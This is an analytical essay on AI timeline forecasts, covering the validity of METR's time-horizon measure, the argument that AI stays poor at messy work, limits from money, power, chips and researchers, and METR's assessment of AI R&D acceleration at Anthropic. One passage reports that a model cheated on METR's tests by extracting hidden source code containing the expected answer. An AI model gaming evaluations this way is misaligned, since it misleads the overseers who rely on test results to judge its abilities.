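### How much the measure can bear

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between two and 30 minutes, but get harder at a fairly steady rate outside that range. It is therefore much easier for AI to progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both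 are tenfold increases.

This correction affects past estimates more than Todd's forecast. It mainly changes the estimates for models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and hardly changes those for the strongest models. All the growth since Todd's starting point has been above 30 minutes, where METR's assumption works well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that longer tasks, like those METR has now added, may not follow the same line.

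The human times are also uncertain. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such problems matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

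An error of 2.3 times is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time matters far more for a forecast about 2030. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would affect the estimated doubling time.

Extrapolating the trend is riskier than measuring it. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also thinks METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

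The tests have also become harder to run. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). With so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Some models also cheat on these tests. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated such cases.

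One defence of METR's trend is that other benchmarks show a similar pattern. Nathan Witkin, who wrote *Against the METR Graph*, replied in *Transformer* that those benchmarks share METR's flaws. He argued that their task times are often guesses, their tasks are unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This is a good reason not to count each benchmark as independent evidence, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the whole rise in task length from minutes to days.

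### The case that AI will stay poor at messy work

Todd's strongest case against his own view is that AI may stay poor at messy tasks, even though it will become superhuman at well-defined ones and keep setting records on benchmarks. Nobody can quickly check whether someone has chosen the right product to build or the right question to study, so reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work. Such work is also mostly absent from pretraining text. AI could therefore improve at it slowly or not at all, and if AI is very bad at it now, four to six more years of progress may not be enough.

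The second part of the argument is that most knowledge work is messy. Software engineers spend much of their time deciding what to build, coordinating with colleagues and understanding huge codebases. In Todd's example, coding is half the job, so even instant coding would only double an engineer's productivity. His main example of messy work is research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. AI may need this ability to speed up AI research.

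That June, 80,000 Hours (2025) published a similar case for longer timelines. It gave the example that AI could already make an accurate diagnosis but couldn't guide a patient through six months of treatment and respond to their changing needs.

Todd's main reply to the messy-work argument was METR's trend. Longer tasks require more context and more abstract planning, so an agent that handles them must be getting better at both. This only partly answers the argument, because METR deliberately chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and people who make the argument already accept that AI will improve at tasks like these.

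He also argued that people can break a long task into shorter ones, such as making a plan and carrying out the first step. That works when the shorter tasks are clear from the start, but in messy work, finding the right ones is often the hard part. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

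Todd also pointed out that the human brain proves such abilities are possible, though this doesn't show whether AI will have them by 2030. His most useful reply may be the more modest point that training in one area often improves performance in others, and that companies were already working hard on reinforcement learning for fuzzier tasks. The question then is how fast AI improves at messy work.

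### Evidence from messier work

METR's own research partly supports the objection. In the original study, the researchers rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and agents did worse on the messier ones. In later work, agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

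The time a task takes humans may not be the right scale for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite research by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

When Todd wrote, he had little evidence of AI speeding up messy work. The materials-science study, which the podcast still includes, would have been evidence of this, but MIT has since disowned it. His other scientific example, the protein-folding system AlphaFold, solved an unusually well-defined problem.

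In METR's randomized trial, by contrast, early-2025 AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*. Good benchmark scores therefore didn't guarantee a practical benefit at that time. The trial is weak evidence about current tools. In November 2026, METR suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

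METR's latest update also tested judgement directly. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are much closer to research taste than debugging is, and the results suggest that Todd's strongest objection still describes current AI fairly well.

But the models are improving at them. METR rated test designs by models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This improvement is evidence against a plateau, but the ratings are too coarse to give a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

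Tests on ordinary office work also show a gap. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. OpenAI found that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

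Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap. Some forecasters, including Todd, have used Epoch AI's index to estimate the METR horizons of newer models. Naam found that such estimates, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate. If horizons on real work are growing just as fast, they are only that far behind the benchmark, and Todd's forecast would still hold, with a modest delay. Naam argues that they are not, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap will widen and the messy-work objection will become much stronger. However, four months is a short period, and the comparison relies on 80%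 horizons, which Moss distrusts.

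## Limits on growth and the claim that progress slows after 2030

Todd's forecast for 2028 depends on computing power and algorithms continuing to improve at recent rates for only a few more years. After that, he expects them to run into five limits: money, electricity, chips, delays in moving data within a training run, and the supply of researchers.

### Money

In spring 2025, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres that could train a GPT-6-sized model in 2028. Todd expected the next tenfold increase to cost hundreds of billions, more than these companies' annual profits and similar in scale to the Apollo programme. The one after that would cost trillions, and he thought it would happen only if AI was already earning trillions or had become a top military priority. These figures are for whole data centres, and a single training run costs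 about a tenth as much.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. If that spending kept growing at its current rate of 4x a year, it would reach about $640 billion a year by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029. Growth will almost certainly have to slow by then, which fits Todd's estimate that compute growth would slow around 2028–2032.

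The leading developers can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That leaves room for a one-off increase of three to five times.

### Electricity, chips and delays

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. The last column compares these runs with GPT-4's, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

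| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (calculations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays in moving data | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Growth of 4x a year would reach roughly that size by 2030. The ranges don't leave much room beyond it. At that rate, training runs would reach the top of the range for power 20 months later, and the top of the range for chips after 28 months. Supply will keep growing after 2030, but it would have to quadruple every year to keep up.

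Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, took 27 megawatts. A training run 5,000 times larger would need about 200 times as much power, because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. That comes to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the best-supplied American company could get 8 gigawatts, enough for the run, but without much to spare.

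Todd instead estimated total demand. He calculated that if AI chip sales stayed at their current level, the chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and that another tenfold increase would take this to 40%. The 40% figure is probably too high because it leaves out improvements in efficiency. If total compute grows 3x a year, a tenfold increase takes about two years. If efficiency keeps improving at the 1.28x a year that Epoch AI found, chips would be about 1.7 times as efficient by then, and the share would be about 24%. That is still nearly six times what all US data centres used in 2024.

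Companies can spend money to raise the limit on power, but only slowly. Epoch AI estimated that they could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. Disputes over the grid could cause further delays. In 2024 Amazon wanted 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal avoided shared grid costs. Construction has still been fast. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

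Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips, and in 2025 it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. Todd thought it could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, but that making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge because its total capacity had recently grown only about 10% a year. If output doubled every year from early 2025, it would grow fivefold by mid-2027 and 50-fold by late 2030, so TSMC would need many new factories before the end of the decade. A war could also cut off supply. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030 at 25%.

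Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from a surge in 2023 to about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world's total AI compute has recently grown faster than that, but it can't outgrow sales indefinitely. Unless sales growth speeds up again, growth in total compute will fall below the 3x a year that Todd assumed.

Data movement limits training because chips need time to exchange results. Some steps have to happen in order, so beyond a certain point more chips don't help. Todd thought this could rule out GPT-7, though he expected engineers to find ways around it. Epoch AI's figures make the limit look less urgent. Todd's GPT-6 needs 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 32 times for each generation. At that rate, GPT-7 would need about 6 × 10²⁹ calculations, and Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the limit is five times higher.

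### Researchers

Todd argues that each algorithmic discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, doubling every 14 months. At that rate, it would have 300,000 by 2033. Many employees don't do research, so these figures overstate the problem, but Todd's point holds for any workforce that has to double every one to three years. He expected hiring to keep up until the end of the decade and then slow in the early 2030s, unless AI could do the work instead.

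### How much slower is slower?

Todd illustrated the combined effect of these limits with an example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year, he wrote, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. The figure is nearly twice too high. At 12x a year, 2.5 years multiplies effective compute by

12^2.5 ≈ 500.

If compute and efficiency each grow 50% a year, effective compute grows 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25x, and the same leap takes

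log 500 / log 2.25 ≈ 7.7 years.

The figure is near 14 years only if total effective compute grows by just about 50% a year, which could happen if efficiency stopped improving altogether. So in Todd's example, progress would run at about a third of its current speed, rather than at less than a fifth.

This is also why he expects the yearly chance of AGI to peak and then fall. Suppose AGI needs some unknown amount of effective compute, and each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that reaches it. If effective compute grows 12x a year, developers complete slightly more than one tenfold increase every year. At 2.25x they complete about a third of one, so the yearly chance falls by two thirds. Todd's sketch shows a larger fall, to perhaps a tenth of the 2025 level. In this simple model, growth would have to slow to about 28% a year to produce that fall. Todd also assumes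 that a smaller expansion makes a new kind of breakthrough less likely, which could account for the difference.

### Can AI pay its own way?

Todd described a race in which AI has to generate enough revenue to pay for the next round of training before that training becomes unaffordable, and has to start contributing to research before companies run out of people to hire.

Revenue has done better than in Todd's pessimistic case, in which AI wouldn't earn enough to justify training runs above $10 billion. In his spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Most of this acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing about 10x a year while OpenAI grew 3–4x. Todd was unsure whether Anthropic could keep growing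 this fast once it could no longer take market share from OpenAI.

OpenAI's revenue is growing fast, but a commenter on the essay's forum version pointed to reports that the company didn't expect to be profitable until 2029. If so, investors will have to pay for part of its expansion until then.

In a 2026 podcast by 80,000 Hours, Todd explained why he thinks growth can fund further growth. If revenue rises fivefold, companies can spend five times as much on chips. The next generation of chips is about twice as efficient, so that spending buys ten times the compute. Recently, ten times the compute has brought in about ten times the revenue.

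This works only if chipmakers can produce enough chips. When spending grows 5x and supply grows 2.5x, some of the money goes into higher prices, and there are signs of this. Todd noted that the price of renting AI chips, which had historically fallen about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Better use of chips is closing part of the gap, since the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year while its compute grew 2.6x.

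Published forecasts already allow for a slowdown. According to a reply in the comments on the AI Futures Project blog, the project's model assumes that compute and human labour will grow more slowly further into the future. The model can therefore have an early median date and still give a sizable chance to much later ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI can replace the missing researchers is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it got free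 use of Anthropic's models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

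When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration isn't real.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has raised Anthropic's pace of progress about 1.7-fold. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

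Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic itself was more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In a companion review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

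One reader, dprkay (2026), interpreted the same graph differently in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggesting that Anthropic's much larger Mythos models had caused a one-time jump and that the underlying pace had then risen 1.63-fold. In spring, Todd had similarly thought that Mythos might be a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. dprkay accepted that METR's data, which also covers later models, rules out a one-time jump as the whole explanation.

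### What a twofold speedup would mean

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks METR's report is the most important news about AI risk in years. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as AI plausibly causing progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. The company said in its filing to go public that it might meet this threshold imminently, but Cotra thinks it already has.

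She argues that researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. The reasoning is easier to follow with Todd's growth rates of 4x a year for compute and 3x for algorithms:

1. Together these normally give 12x a year. Twice the pace would be 12 × 12 = 144x.
2. If compute still grows 4x, algorithms have to supply the other 36x, which takes 3.3 times their usual pace.
3. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't speed up, the increase in labour has to be the square of the speedup, or about 11x.

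Cotra's own assumptions give 4–9x, which she raises to perhaps 10x because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that this is close to the 12x Anthropic's staff report informally, but the match adds only limited support. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

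The result also depends heavily on the twofold speedup. If the true figure is 1.4, the same calculation gives a labour increase of only 3.6x. That would be much closer to what Todd found in spring, when Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive. Todd doubted even that figure and preferred Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research's estimate of 1.6x. He thought a 1.6x gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.2x, which is noticeable but too little to start an intelligence explosion.

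Cotra claims that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report similarly. But the acceleration compounds only if each gain in AI ability speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next gain. One year of data, mostly from tasks with clear answers, can't establish that this is happening.

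Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, has the opposite worry, that current methods may be getting too expensive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists several of his essays on this. He argues that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient for the most advanced models. A long chain of reasoning may end in a single right-or-wrong signal, whereas pretraining gives a model something to learn from at every word. He also argues that recent gains have come mostly from letting models think for longer. This costs money every time someone uses the model, whereas developers pay for training only once.

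If Ord is right, the limits on chips and power will matter sooner than the benchmark trends suggest, because each new ability will use more of the scarce supply of both. The cost of reaching any given score falls rapidly, so abilities that are expensive at first soon become cheap. This weakens Ord's argument but doesn't fully answer it, because the newest abilities are the ones that would automate research, and they could still be expensive when the limits take effect.

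### From two scenarios to three

In 2025 Todd planned for either transformative AI by about 2030 or a slowdown. He treated mixed cases, such as a conflict over Taiwan delaying AGI until the early 2030s, as complications.

By spring 2026 he thought that current trends would probably lead to something like AGI in three to four years, or in one to two if progress was accelerating. He had visited the San Francisco area in February, and was shocked to hear forecasters with some of the best records give a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that same year. In the podcast, which he recorded with Zershaaneh Qureshi in May, he described three scenarios:

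- The AI companies are right. AI can do AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by 2028–2030. Each company could then run the equivalent of about 10 million researchers.
- The companies are somewhat too optimistic. Bottlenecks and slower growth in compute delay automated research until the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out fairly soon and more compute becomes too expensive. Progress then stays on a plateau, possibly for several decades.

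A slowdown after 2030 does not necessarily mean AGI is far off. On Todd's numbers, the length of the delay depends on how close AI is to AGI when the slowdown begins. If effective compute grows 2.25x a year instead of 12x, progress that used to take one year takes about three years. If the slowdown begins in 2030 and AGI is then one year away at the old pace, it arrives in 2033. If it is ten years away, it arrives around 2060.
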